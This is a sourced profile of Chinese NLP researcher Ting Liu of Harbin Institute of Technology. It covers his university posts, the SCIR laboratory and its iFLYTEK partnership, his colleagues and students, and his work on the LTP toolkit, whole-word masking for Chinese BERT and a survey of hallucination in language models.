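# Ting Liu (刘挺) of Harbin Institute of Technology: career, laboratory and research

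## Who is Ting Liu, and what posts and honours has he held?

Ting Liu (刘挺) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which uses computers to analyse and produce human language. He is a professor and a vice president at Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT, 哈尔滨工业大学), a research university with its main campus in the north-eastern city of Harbin. He also sits on the standing committee of the university's Communist Party committee. For many years he led SCIR, HIT's laboratory for language processing and social computing, which Bing Qin now directs.

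Both administrative titles are current. 彭 (2026) used them in July in *共筑AI+机器人硬科技产业生态*, a Heilongjiang Daily report on a gathering of HIT alumni who run AI and robotics companies. 李 (2026) also used them in *刘挺：努力探索教育科技人才一体化育人新路*, a People's Daily Online story of 4 December about a forum of university presidents in Beijing, where Liu had spoken a week earlier. 哈尔滨工业大学 lists him first among 26 professors on the staff list of its School of Artificial Intelligence. It gives his fields as NLP and social computing, which uses data from social media and other online activity to study how people behave.

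### Namesakes

In Latin letters without tone marks, 刘挺 is spelled the same as 刘婷, a common woman's name, and several other Chinese names. The computer science bibliography dblp, which is meant to have a separate page for every researcher, numbers the people who share the spelling. Liu is *Ting Liu 0001*, and the seventeen other numbered Ting Lius include researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

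Two namesakes are especially easy to mistake for him. Ting Liu 0008 is also at HIT, in the Department of Control Science and Engineering, so a paper by a Ting Liu at HIT may not be his. Another Ting Liu, an associate professor at Siena in New York State, also works on NLP. According to Siena's *Ting Liu*, that researcher earned a doctorate at the University at Albany in 2009 and studies information extraction and "Social Computational Linguistics", which sound very close to the Harbin professor's interests.

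Even dblp has not finished sorting the papers under this name. In 2024 its general page for the name, *Ting Liu*, held more than 280 papers not yet assigned to a particular person, on subjects from infrared target detection to autism in children. At least three were his: a fact-checking dataset on the war in Ukraine, a paper on question answering, and one on machine translation where Bing Qin's first name was missing a letter. dblp has since added all three to his own page. Any count of his papers based on dblp is therefore approximate. The safest way to identify his papers is to check for the characters 刘挺, the laboratory's name in the affiliation, and familiar co-authors, especially Bing Qin, who co-wrote most of his recent papers.

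### From doctorate to vice president

dblp lists one degree, a doctorate from HIT's Department of Computer Science in 1998, with no supervisor. HIT's staff entry for him contains nothing about his education. His earlier degrees, his first teaching post and his promotion to professor have no dates in either place. Every affiliation in both records is with HIT, but neither is a full curriculum vitae, and a year or two of work elsewhere could easily be missing.

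Liu was supervising research students by the mid-2010s. Qingfu Zhu began a master's degree under him in September 2015 and a doctorate a year later, according to Zhu's profile in the laboratory's directory of members (哈尔滨工业大学, *成员信息*). Chinese universities treat the right to supervise doctorates as a separate qualification (博导), and HIT lists it beside Liu's professorship.

Liu's next known post was in HIT's Faculty of Computing, which brought the university's computing schools together in 2020. Harbin Institute of Technology's *Members of Management Team* lists him as both director of the faculty and dean of its School of Computer Science and Technology. The heads of the other schools serve under him as vice directors, including the deans of software and of cyberspace science in Harbin and the deans of computer science at HIT's Weihai and Shenzhen campuses. The Chinese version of the director's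 message, 哈尔滨工业大学's *学部主任寄语*, also includes a School of Artificial Intelligence in the faculty, and HIT now lists Liu in that school.

HIT gives no dates for his time as director or dean. He cannot have become director before 2020, because the faculty did not yet exist. The line-up seems to predate the School of Artificial Intelligence, since it has no dean for that school and omits Weinan Zhang, whom HIT's staff list now gives as the school's executive dean and a deputy director of the faculty. Liu's entry on that list mentions the vice presidency but no faculty post, which suggests he has given up the directorship, though a short entry could leave it out.

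Liu was a vice president of Harbin Institute of Technology by September 2025, according to a copy of the university's *Leadership & Administration* from that month. The list gives no appointment dates, so he may have become vice president well before then. A later version still includes Liu but omits two senior figures, An Shi and Shen Yi.

### What the two titles mean

Under China's Higher Education Law, the president of a public university runs teaching, research and administration under the leadership of the university's Party committee. The committee decides major questions, such as plans for reform and who heads the university's departments. A vice president assists the president and usually takes charge of a few areas, such as research or student affairs. A smaller standing committee acts for the Party committee between its full meetings. Liu is a vice president and a member of the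 standing committee, so he has a say in the university's main decisions and then helps carry them out.

HIT's English titles obscure this. In the later version of Harbin Institute of Technology's *Leadership & Administration*, Liu is "Member of the HIT Council, Vice President". The "Council" is the Party committee. Chen Jie heads the list as Chair of the HIT Council, and 钟 (2026), in *江苏省副省长赵岩调任哈尔滨工业大学党委书记*, calls Chen the university's former Party secretary. Not every vice president has a seat on the Council; Fan Feng, for example, is listed without one.

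China's central authorities appoint the university's president and Party secretary. The Party's Central Committee made Han Jiecai president in July 2021, as Harbin Institute of Technology (2021) announced. In September 2026 the central authorities approved Zhao Yan, previously a vice governor of Jiangsu province, as Party secretary, according to 新华网's *赵岩同志任哈尔滨工业大学党委书记* (2026). Zhao is therefore Liu's new superior on the Party side.

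The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which runs HIT, probably appoints its vice presidents. The ministry also runs Harbin Engineering University, in the same city. In December 2025 the ministry's Party group put Yin Hang on that university's standing committee and made Yin a vice president in one decision, with a year's probation (Harbin Engineering University, 2025). Liu was very likely appointed the same way, but this is an inference from Yin's case.

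Liu's areas of responsibility are unclear, because HIT's leadership list does not show how the vice presidents divide their work. His public appearances give a faint hint. HIT's Advanced Technology Research Institute, which helps turn university research into businesses, hosted the July 2026 alumni event, and the November forum was about the joint development of education, science and talent. These two events are weak evidence, since vice presidents speak at all sorts of gatherings.

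### The two learned societies

The Chinese Information Processing Society of China (CIPSC, 中国中文信息学会) is the national learned society for Chinese-language computing. It does much of its work through specialist committees, including ones for computational linguistics, speech, information retrieval, affective computing (the analysis of emotion) and social media processing. The China Computer Federation (CCF, 中国计算机学会) covers all of computer science and is far larger. Hong Mei, who became its president in 2020, describes it on his personal homepage at Peking University as China's largest computer science research community, with over 70,000 professional members by that year.

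Several of Liu's colleagues hold offices in CIPSC and CCF. Harbin Institute of Technology's staff list gives Bing Qin as an executive council member of CIPSC and chair of its affective computing committee, and Wanxiang Che as deputy chair and secretary-general of the committee on computational linguistics. Weinan Zhang sits on CCF's council. Xiao Ding and Yanyan Zhao, also from the school, are members of the committee on social media processing, and Ding is its secretary. Ding and Zhao have both written many papers with Liu.

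The staff list includes Liu's CCF fellowship but no office in either society, and nothing in it connects him with founding or chairing the social media committee. This is weak evidence that he never held such a post, because his entry is a single line, shorter than those of many junior colleagues, and a university vice president has little reason to use it for committee work.

### Personal honours

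The same line contains three distinctions that belong to Liu personally. HIT gives no year for any of them.

He is a CCF fellow (会士), the federation's highest grade of membership, above the senior membership that several of his colleagues hold. None of the other 25 professors on the list is listed as a fellow in their entry.

HIT also calls him a "national-level high-level talent" (国家级高层次人才). Universities use this phrase for people selected by one of several state talent programmes, without naming the programme, so it doesn't show which award Liu won or what he won it for. It does indicate seniority, since Che and Zhang have the corresponding title for younger researchers, 国家级青年人才.

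Liu's third distinction is his role as "expert and chief scientist" of national key research and development projects, which the Chinese state funds through a large grant programme that succeeded its older 973 and 863 schemes. The chief scientist is responsible for a whole project. Such a project usually has several parts (课题), each with its own leader. Bing Qin's entry, for example, lists her as the leader of one part. HIT does not specify how many projects Liu has headed or on what subjects. The English version of the entry has "projects" in the plural, but the Chinese wording could equally refer to one project.

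### Prizes won by teams

In 2024 HIT gave its top grade of award for graduate teaching (特等奖) to six projects, including a Faculty of Computing scheme for training advanced AI specialists. Liu is the first-named contributor to the scheme in the university's list of results, *2024年省高等教育（研究生）教学成果奖暨校级研究生教育教学成果奖评审结果*. HIT also intended to nominate the scheme for the provincial teaching prize. The award carries less weight than outside recognition because it came from Liu's own university, where he was a senior figure.

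The research prizes are more impressive and much harder to attribute. In Harbin Institute of Technology's *Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics* (2021), a short profile of SCIR, the university credits the laboratory with four:

- A second prize of the National Science and Technology Progress Award, a state award for putting research to practical use. Second prize is the lower of its two ordinary grades, but it is still a national honour.
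- A first prize of the Qian Weichang Chinese Information Processing Science and Technology Award, the specialist award in Liu's own field. Its name honours the Chinese scientist Qian Weichang.
- A first prize of the provincial Science and Technology Progress Award.
- A second prize of the provincial Technological Invention Award.

HIT published the profile on 24 December 2021, so the laboratory had won all four prizes by then. The profile doesn't give the years, project titles or winners' names. Chinese science awards of this kind rank the members of a winning team, and the person ranked first can claim far more credit than the person ranked eighth. Liu's long leadership of the laboratory makes it plausible that he was on some or all of the winning teams, but his staff entry lists none of the four prizes, and it would be wrong to credit him with any of them without the lists of winners.

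The same caution applies to a more recent award. In January 2026, Harbin Institute of Technology announced on the laboratory's site that HFL, its joint laboratory with the speech-technology company iFLYTEK, had won a 2025 best paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society, an international engineering body. The headline does not name the paper or its authors.

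## How did his laboratory grow, and who built it with him?

SCIR, also known as HIT-SCIR, dates from about 2000, two or three years after Liu finished his doctorate. The copyright line on its website starts in 2001, and the laboratory lists Bing Qin as a doctoral student of the 2000 intake. Neither fact establishes the founding date, since Qin may have started her doctorate before the group had a name, and the website could have gone up a year or more after the group formed.

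Language research at HIT began much earlier, in the 1960s, according to *Recent advances on NLP research in Harbin Institute of Technology* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2007). It counts three HIT laboratories for Chinese information processing, including the Machine Intelligence and Translation Laboratory. Liu was one of the paper's four authors, so his group was presumably among the three. It is unclear whether the group split off from an older laboratory or started from scratch. Two of his co-authors, Zhao Tiejun and Guan Yi, are still professors in the same school as Liu, and Yang Muyun runs a separate Research Center on Language Technology there. A language paper from HIT therefore need not come from Liu's laboratory, SCIR.

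### Two names, one set of initials

The initials were in use by 2011, when Liu and four colleagues entered a system called HITSCIR in NTCIR-9, an international evaluation of search technology, according to the bibliography kept by the research group Webis. Their task was subtopic mining, which means working out the different things a person might want from a short, vague query. The laboratory was then actively researching information retrieval, the science of search, which was also part of its name.

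In September 2018 the laboratory still used its old name, Research Center for Social Computing and Information Retrieval (社会计算与信息检索研究中心), in HIT-SCIR's *哈工大SCIR多名师生参加COLING 2018* (2018), a report on its papers at a conference in Santa Fe. Graduate students who arrived in 2020 also put the old name on their profiles. The profile that Harbin Institute of Technology released on 24 December 2021 has "Interactive Robotics" (交互机器人) in its title, though its text still begins with the old name. The name therefore probably changed between late 2020 and the end of 2021, unless someone retitled the profile later, as happened with the laboratory's list of graduates, which is dated May 2014 but has the new name in its heading.

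Some profiles still use the old name. One doctoral student's profile gives it beside a visit abroad that began in January 2022. Qin's entry on HIT's staff list also uses it, and must date from 2023 or later because it mentions a citation ranking for that year. In *Yanpeng Tong*, Tong uses the new name for the centre he joined in autumn 2022, and the laboratory also used the new name when it advertised for graduate students in July 2026.

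HIT's profile does not explain the change. The new name keeps the initials, under which the laboratory had by then published papers for at least a decade. The robotics half fits the interests of Weinan Zhang, who works on social robots and on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. But none of the laboratory's groups is named after robots or retrieval.

It is unclear when Qin became director. 哈尔滨工业大学 lists her as director in the same entry, which was written or last revised in 2023 or later, so she held the post by then. She may have taken over some years before. The entry doesn't date the handover, and HIT's staff list doesn't give the years when Liu was in charge.

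### The groups and their size

SCIR now has eight research groups. They cover language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks), affective computing, dialogue, decision intelligence and brain-inspired computing, knowledge computing, trustworthy generation, health, and question answering.

This arrangement is only months old. In January 2026 HIT-SCIR's website listed nine groups, including separate ones for decision intelligence and brain-inspired computing. By July those two had merged and three others had new titles. Language analysis had become language agents, text generation had become trustworthy generation, and knowledge mining had become knowledge computing. The first two kept their abbreviations, LA and TG, much as the laboratory had kept its own. The new titles follow the field's move from analysing sentences towards building systems that act on what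 they read, and its growing concern with whether their output is true. The titles alone don't show how much the groups' daily work has changed.

In January 2026 the laboratory released the second version of 风筝 ("Kite"), a large language model for knowledge about spaceflight, and described a series of systems in which several AI agents join human doctors in a consultation. In July it presented TEA-Bench, a test of dialogue agents that can use outside tools while giving emotional support.

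The most recent headcount is from HIT's 2021 profile, which lists seven faculty members: four professors, an associate professor and two lecturers. It also credits the centre with about 500 papers "in recent years", a large number for seven people unless students and outside partners did much of the work. The faculty has probably grown since. Liu, Qin, Wanxiang Che, Weinan Zhang and Yanyan Zhao are all full professors with ties to the laboratory, and Xiao Ding holds the post of researcher (研究员).

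The website's member directory had 259 records in January 2026, but that number doesn't measure the laboratory's current size because the directory includes students who wrote their profiles years ago. It also has an old entry for Wang Haifeng, from when he was a vice president of the internet company Baidu and a visiting professor at HIT.

### Who pays

By HIT's count in 2021, the centre had finished or was working on more than 100 projects. The money came from the state's 973 programme for basic research and 863 programme for high technology, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, international partners and companies. HIT's profile doesn't list amounts, so the balance between state and company money is unknown.

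The state funded several of the language group's projects. HIT-SCIR lists a 973 grant, with a number beginning 2014, for theory and methods of processing Chinese on the internet. A later grant, numbered 2020, funds work on extracting knowledge from text on any subject and analysing sentence meaning in depth. It comes from the "new generation AI" part of Innovation 2030, a national programme of large science projects. Two smaller grants from the Natural Science Foundation are for dependency analysis, which identifies which words in a sentence depend on which others. One covers dependency analysis of meaning across several languages, and the other covers estimating how far to trust each part of an analysis.

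Individual members also bring in national funding. Qin leads a key project of the Natural Science Foundation, and Zhang leads a project for young scientists under the national key research and development programme.

### HFL, the laboratory shared with iFLYTEK

SCIR's best-documented company partner is iFLYTEK. The two founded HFL, a joint laboratory, in 2014 as part of the company's "Super Brain" project, according to Harbin Institute of Technology's *Gorgeous! HFL Won Complete Victory in the 5th Chinese Grammatical Error Diagnosis* (2018). The project aimed to take iFLYTEK's AI from "listening and speaking" to "understanding and thinking". The university lists HFL as one of the Faculty of Computing's three joint laboratories with companies; the other two are with Huawei and Tencent. HFL is also one of iFLYTEK's core research and development teams, so its results belong to both the company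 and the university.

The founding plan describes long-term cooperation on shared topics, including reading comprehension, essay scoring, conversation and cleaning up speech recognition output, but it does not divide the work between the two partners. In practice, SCIR seems to supply language research and trained people, while iFLYTEK supplies speech technology, its own research staff and a way to get the work into products. Fu Ruiji, for example, started as a doctoral student at SCIR in 2009, went to iFLYTEK, and by 2018 was both vice dean of its Beijing research arm and assistant director of HFL.

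The partnership had by then reached the most people through essay marking. HFL's software learns from human markers' scores and assesses handwriting, vocabulary, fluency, style, structure and topic. By 2018 it was helping human markers in many national examinations, with millions of candidates.

Grammar correction was much further from practical use. In 2018 HFL entered a contest among thirteen institutions to find and fix mistakes in Chinese sentences written by foreigners. Its system first used a neural network, helped by statistics on Chinese usage, to label the likely errors in each sentence. Such statistics can help with the choice between 的 and 地, for example, two particles that sound the same, because the right one depends on the neighbouring words. The system then combined the labels from several such networks and suggested replacements based on the context. HFL came first in three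 of the four tasks and second in the other. Yet its winning score for correction was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.25 when it could offer three suggestions. HIT conceded in its own report that results at this level were far from practical use.

The laboratory's research has since changed with the field. HFL now lists large language models, machine reading comprehension and pre-trained language models as its main topics, and its work includes Chinese versions of Google's BERT.

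### The colleagues

Bing Qin (秦兵), who now directs the laboratory, has been with it almost from the start. She is the earliest doctoral student on its list of graduates, which does not name her supervisor. She began her doctorate only two years after Liu finished his, which makes her closer to a contemporary than to a later pupil, and she has co-authored most of his recent papers. She works on NLP and large language models, with a particular interest in affective computing, where she and Yanyan Zhao supervise students together. Forbes put her on its 2020 list of women in technology, and Elsevier included her among its highly cited scholars every year from 2020 to 2023.

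Wanxiang Che (车万翔) joined as a doctoral student in 2004 and stayed. He specialises in language analysis, and he and Liu worked with others to develop LTP, the laboratory's software for analysing Chinese text. HIT-SCIR's undated profile, *Wanxiang Che*, lists him as vice director of the laboratory, and HIT also lists him as deputy dean of its Institute of Artificial Intelligence. He has been a visiting scholar at Stanford. Of the four colleagues, he has the most prominent role in the field's international bodies. He was programme co-chair of ACL 2025, the main annual conference in NLP, and shared responsibility for choosing its papers. He is also secretary-general of the Asia-Pacific chapter of the association that runs the conference.

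Weinan Zhang (张伟男), of the 2010 intake, works on dialogue and robots and is now executive dean of the School of Artificial Intelligence. He and Liu have supervised graduate students together, and they co-wrote two of the laboratory's six papers at the 2018 conference in Santa Fe. One was about making a chatbot's replies fit the earlier conversation. The other was about how a program can work out who or what is meant when Chinese speakers leave out a pronoun.

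Xiaocheng Feng (冯骁骋), from a younger generation, earned his doctorate at HIT in 2018 with a dissertation that won a CIPSC prize. He is already a professor and associate dean of the same school, and also has an appointment at Pengcheng Laboratory. He works on text generation, machine translation and multilingual processing, and co-wrote the survey of hallucination in language models with Liu and Qin.

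### Where the doctoral graduates went

The laboratory's list of graduates shows doctoral students by year of entry, usually with an employer. The table covers the first 27 names, from Qin in 2000 to the early part of the 2011 intake. Qin's employer is missing from the list but appears in HIT's staff list.

| Destination | Graduates | Details |
|---|---|---|
| HIT | 5 | Bing Qin, Wanxiang Che, Yanyan Zhao, Weinan Zhang, Xiao Ding |
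| Other universities in mainland China | 7 | Two at Soochow University; one each at Harbin Engineering, Northwest Normal, Tianjin, Capital Normal and Beijing Institute of Technology |
| Universities abroad | 2 | A teaching post in Addis Ababa and a postdoctoral post in Singapore |
| Research institutes | 2 | One at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one in Singapore |
| Tencent | 3 | One of them by way of City University of Hong Kong |
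| Baidu | 3 | One as a postdoctoral researcher |
| iFLYTEK | 1 | Fu Ruiji |
| Microsoft Research Asia | 1 | |
| No employer given | 3 | |

Of the 24 with a known destination, 14 went to universities and eight to companies. Most of these are early-career jobs, and some people will have moved since.

The five who stayed matter most to the laboratory. They include its director, its vice director and the dean who runs the school day to day, so SCIR's leadership after Liu comes largely from its own doctoral programme. This continuity probably helps explain how Liu could move into university administration without the laboratory losing its direction. Few of its senior people trained anywhere else, though Che spent time at Stanford and Zhao at Berkeley.

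The table covers the whole laboratory and names no supervisors, so it does not show which students were Liu's own. Firm evidence that Liu supervised them exists for only a few later students, including Qingfu Zhu, Jingwen Hu and Xuesong Wang. Hu and Wang both began graduate work in September 2020 under Liu and Weinan Zhang jointly.

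## What has his research produced, and what has he said about AI?

Liu's papers range from work on software that splits Chinese sentences into words to a survey of why language models make things up. He co-wrote almost all of them. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. This is only a convention, so author order can't show what Liu contributed to a paper.

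### LTP, a toolkit for Chinese text

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to work out where each word begins and ends before it can analyse the grammar. SCIR's Language Technology Platform (LTP) does both. *N-LTP* (Che, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the version built on neural networks. Liu is the last of the paper's four authors.

Take the eight-character sentence 他研究生命的起源, "He studies the origin of life." A correct analysis looks like this:

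| Word | Meaning | Part of speech | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 他 | he | pronoun | 研究 | subject |
| 研究 | study | verb | nothing (root of the sentence) | |
| 生命 | life | noun | 起源 | modifier |
| 的 | (no English equivalent) | particle | 生命 | marks the modifier |
| 起源 | origin | noun | 研究 | object |

The first step, word segmentation, produces the left-hand column. It is harder than it looks because the second, third and fourth characters together spell 研究生, "graduate student". A simple program that always picks the longest word in its dictionary would wrongly choose 研究生 and leave 命 on its own. A better program uses the rest of the sentence to reject that reading.

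Part-of-speech tagging comes next. The word 研究 can be a verb ("study") or a noun ("research") without changing form. Here it follows a pronoun and has an object, so it must be a verb. Dependency parsing then links every word except the main verb to the one word it depends on, forming a tree with the main verb at its root.

LTP also does three tasks that the table leaves out. Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations, and the example sentence has none. Semantic role labelling marks who did what to whom. In the example, "he" does the studying and "the origin of life" is what he studies. Semantic dependency parsing also deals with meaning, but it lets a word depend on more than one other word, which a grammatical tree does not allow. In "He asked Tom to fetch the coat", it can link "Tom" to both "asked" and "fetch", because Tom receives the request and does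 the fetching.

Earlier toolkits such as Stanza use an independent model for each task. N-LTP uses one pre-trained network for all six because the tasks have a lot in common. For example, a program that has identified 研究 as a verb in a sentence has a better chance of finding its object. But a network trained on all the tasks at once can end up worse at each one than a model trained for that task alone. Che and colleagues therefore trained single-task models first and used them as teachers, so that the shared network learned from their predictions as well as from human annotations. They intended this technique, known as knowledge distillation, to make the shared network outperform its teachers.

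N-LTP was, to its developers' knowledge, the first toolkit to cover all six tasks for Chinese. Large language models have since made explicit grammatical analysis less necessary, because they can answer a question or translate a sentence without first building a parse tree. But word segmentation that is fast and needs little computing power is still useful, including for training language models.

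### Whole-word masking

Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned language by predicting the small share of its training text that was hidden from it. The Chinese version treated every character as a separate unit and hid characters one at a time. Most Chinese words have two or more characters, so the visible part of a word often made the hidden part easy to guess.

Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, changed which characters to hide. Liu is the third of seven authors. The sentence 使用语言模型来预测下一个词, "Use a language model to predict the next word", shows the difference:

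- **Hiding one character:** 使用语言□型来预测下一个词. The word for "model" is 模型, and its second character is still visible. The network can fill the gap from that character and the word for "language" just before it.
- **Hiding the whole word:** 使用语言□□来预测下一个词. Now the gap could also hold 知识 ("knowledge") or 规则 ("rules"), and the network has to use the whole sentence to choose.

The network still predicts one character at a time, and the finished model takes ordinary text as input, with no word boundaries marked. Only training requires word boundaries, which Cui and colleagues identified with LTP. Two years later, another team's *ChineseBERT* (2021) also used LTP to find word boundaries, and combined whole-word masking with the older character masking.

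Whole-word masking improved results slightly. One of the tests was CMRC 2018, a collection of Chinese passages with questions whose answers a program must find in the text. HFL, SCIR's joint laboratory with iFLYTEK, had created it. Averaged over repeated runs, Google's BERT found the exact answer to 68.7% of the test questions, and the version with whole-word masking found 69.1%. On harder questions that require combining several clues, the score rose more, from 17.0% to 19.3%. A larger model, with more training text and a revised training method, reached 72.4% on the test questions and 30.1% on the harder ones, so those other changes seem to have mattered much more than the masking.

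Even the small gain may not be entirely due to whole-word masking, because Cui and colleagues started from Google's finished Chinese model and trained it further. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* They trained one model with character masking, one with whole-word masking and one with both, then tested how well each corrected faulty sentences by replacing or inserting characters. Character masking worked best when the correction needed a single character, and whole-word masking helped when it needed more than one. On ordinary tasks that involve judging whole sentences, the three models did about equally well.

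This paper won the award that HIT announced for HFL in January 2026. iFLYTEK (2026) names it as a winner of the IEEE Signal Processing Society's 2025 Best Paper Award, in the version published in *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing*. In its announcement, the company credits only its own research institute, which is misleading. The 2019 version has seven authors, and four of them, including Liu, give HIT as an affiliation. Liu shares the award as a co-author, but the first author, Yiming Cui, who belonged to both HIT and iFLYTEK, has the strongest claim to it.

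The prize probably owed more to the release of the trained models, which other researchers working on Chinese could download and use, than to a gain of a fraction of a point on a reading test. By January 2026, iFLYTEK counted over 1,900 citations of the paper and more than 10,000 stars, a form of bookmark, for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### The survey of hallucination

By 2023 the field had moved from models that fill in blanks to large language models that write whole answers, and those answers were often wrong. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the fast-growing research on this problem and proposes a way of classifying the errors, their causes and the possible remedies. Liu is the last of its eleven authors, after Xiaocheng Feng and Bing Qin. Eight of the eleven were at HIT and three were at Huawei. The survey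 is 58 pages long in its journal version and contains no major experiment of its own.

Earlier researchers mostly studied hallucination in narrow tasks such as summarising, where they could compare the output with a source text. But people ask chatbots about anything, often with no source text, so the survey divides hallucinations into two classes.

A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. For example, a model asked who first walked on the Moon might name Charles Lindbergh in 1951 instead of Neil Armstrong in 1969. The term also covers fabrications, such as an animal that never existed.

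A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or asked for, or contradicts itself. In the survey's example, a model summarises a news article about the conflict between Israel and Hamas and changes the date from October 2023 to October 2006. It is also a faithfulness hallucination when a model answers a question it was supposed to translate, or sets out an equation correctly and then gets the last step wrong.

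An output can contain one of the two classes of error without the other. For example, a summary that repeats an article's false claim is faithful to the article but untrue. If the summary corrects the claim without saying so, it is true but no longer matches its source. A developer who measures only one class of error may miss the other.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) makes the same distinction between factuality and faithfulness. It also uses an older one between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, and extrinsic hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the training data or with reality. The two pairs of terms overlap heavily, which makes results from different papers awkward to compare.

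#### Causes and remedies

Huang and colleagues trace hallucinations to three stages in the life of a model and match remedies to each.

Errors can start in the training data. Models repeat common misconceptions because their training text repeats them. That text also contains little about obscure subjects and nothing about events after it was collected. One remedy is to filter the data before training. Another is model editing, which changes a particular fact inside a finished network without retraining it. A third is retrieval, where the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval is the most practical of these for recent events, but the search may return the wrong document, or the model may not use the right one.

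Training can also cause problems. During its initial training a model continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to more. Later training may teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, if the example answers contain facts it never learned. It may also teach the model to flatter, if human raters prefer answers that agree with them. The survey's remedies include changing the network's design and training objective, and collecting human judgements in better ways. Some researchers have also tried to reduce flattery by adjusting a model's internal signals as it runs.

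The last stage is generation, when the model writes its answer one small piece at a time. Systems usually choose each piece partly at random, which varies the writing but sometimes produces a wrong name or date. One remedy reduces the randomness as a sentence goes on, on the grounds that the later words tend to carry the facts. Another has the model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer those separately and revise the draft.

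Models can also lose sight of a document they were given and fall back on what they remember. Context-aware decoding counters this by calculating every possible next word's score twice, once with the document and once without:

final score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

The number α sets the strength of the correction. If the document has "2023" but the model's memory favours "2006", the subtraction lowers the probability of "2006". This makes the answer more faithful to the document, but if the document is wrong, the answer will be too.

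It is rarely possible to tell from an answer alone which of the three stages caused an error. A wrong date, for example, could come from bad data, from training that rewarded confidence or from an unlucky random choice. The three-stage scheme is most useful to someone building a system, who can see which remedies are available at each stage.

Cossio starts from a theoretical argument that hallucination is inevitable in any computable language model, whatever its design or training. This would prevent any remedy from eliminating errors completely, but it leaves plenty of room to make them rarer, which most of the methods in the survey try to do.

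#### Later work at the laboratory

Lei Huang, the survey's first author, went on to work on faithfulness with Xiaocheng Feng, Bing Qin and others. Their 2025 paper, *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, deals with models that write long answers from supplied documents. Language models have parts called retrieval heads that specialise in picking up information from the text they are given. The team switched some of these off so that the model produced realistic unfaithful answers. They then trained it on labelled faithful and unfaithful answers so that it learned the difference. When the model writes a new answer, the method compares what it would write under each label and steers it towards the faithful version.

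The team tested the method on a benchmark they assembled from five existing question sets. Their model was more faithful to the documents than GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of the time. The method addresses only the second of the survey's two classes, since a model can follow its documents closely and still repeat their mistakes.

### Public statements

Eleven people wrote the survey, so quoting its conclusions as Liu's personal opinions would be a mistake. His recent public appearances have mostly been as a senior university figure.

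In October 2025 he chaired a plenary forum on how large models can develop, at the China Computer Federation's annual congress in Harbin, according to Harbin Institute of Technology (2025). The university says the congress had more than 12,000 registered participants. Its account attributes no views on the forum's subject to Liu.

The appearance closest to his research was a keynote on AI and the social sciences, which HIT-SCIR published on 9 January 2026. According to the headline, he gave it at the seventh national forum on computational social science, held together with the first academic forum on AI for the social sciences. Computational social science uses large datasets and computer models to study society, so it is close to the social computing in the laboratory's name. The headline doesn't include the date of the talk or its argument.

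Liu has also spoken to AI and robotics entrepreneurs from HIT, in remarks that 彭 reported on 16 July 2026. Nearly 100 people attended, including investors and local officials. In the newspaper's paraphrase, Liu promised that the university would keep bringing alumni in these fields together and would help connect research with industry, money and talent. He hoped they would draw on HIT's strengths in AI and robotics to expand their businesses and work more closely with the university. He described their shared goal as an AI and robotics industry in which HIT and its alumni set the national standard. The reported remarks are what one would expect a vice president to tell successful graduates, and they don't mention the risks or reliability of AI.

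On 27 November 2026 Liu spoke at People's Daily Online's forum of university presidents in Beijing. Leaders and experts from nearly 100 universities took part, according to 人民网's *2026大学校长论坛* (2026). The sessions covered training exceptional students through research, giving universities distinct roles and turning research into products. 李's headline summarizes Liu's speech as a call for universities to seek a new way of educating people that brings education, science and talent together. The wording closely follows national policy, which has treated the three as a single task since the Communist Party's congress in 2022. The headline is therefore better evidence of HIT's official priorities than of Liu's own views on AI.
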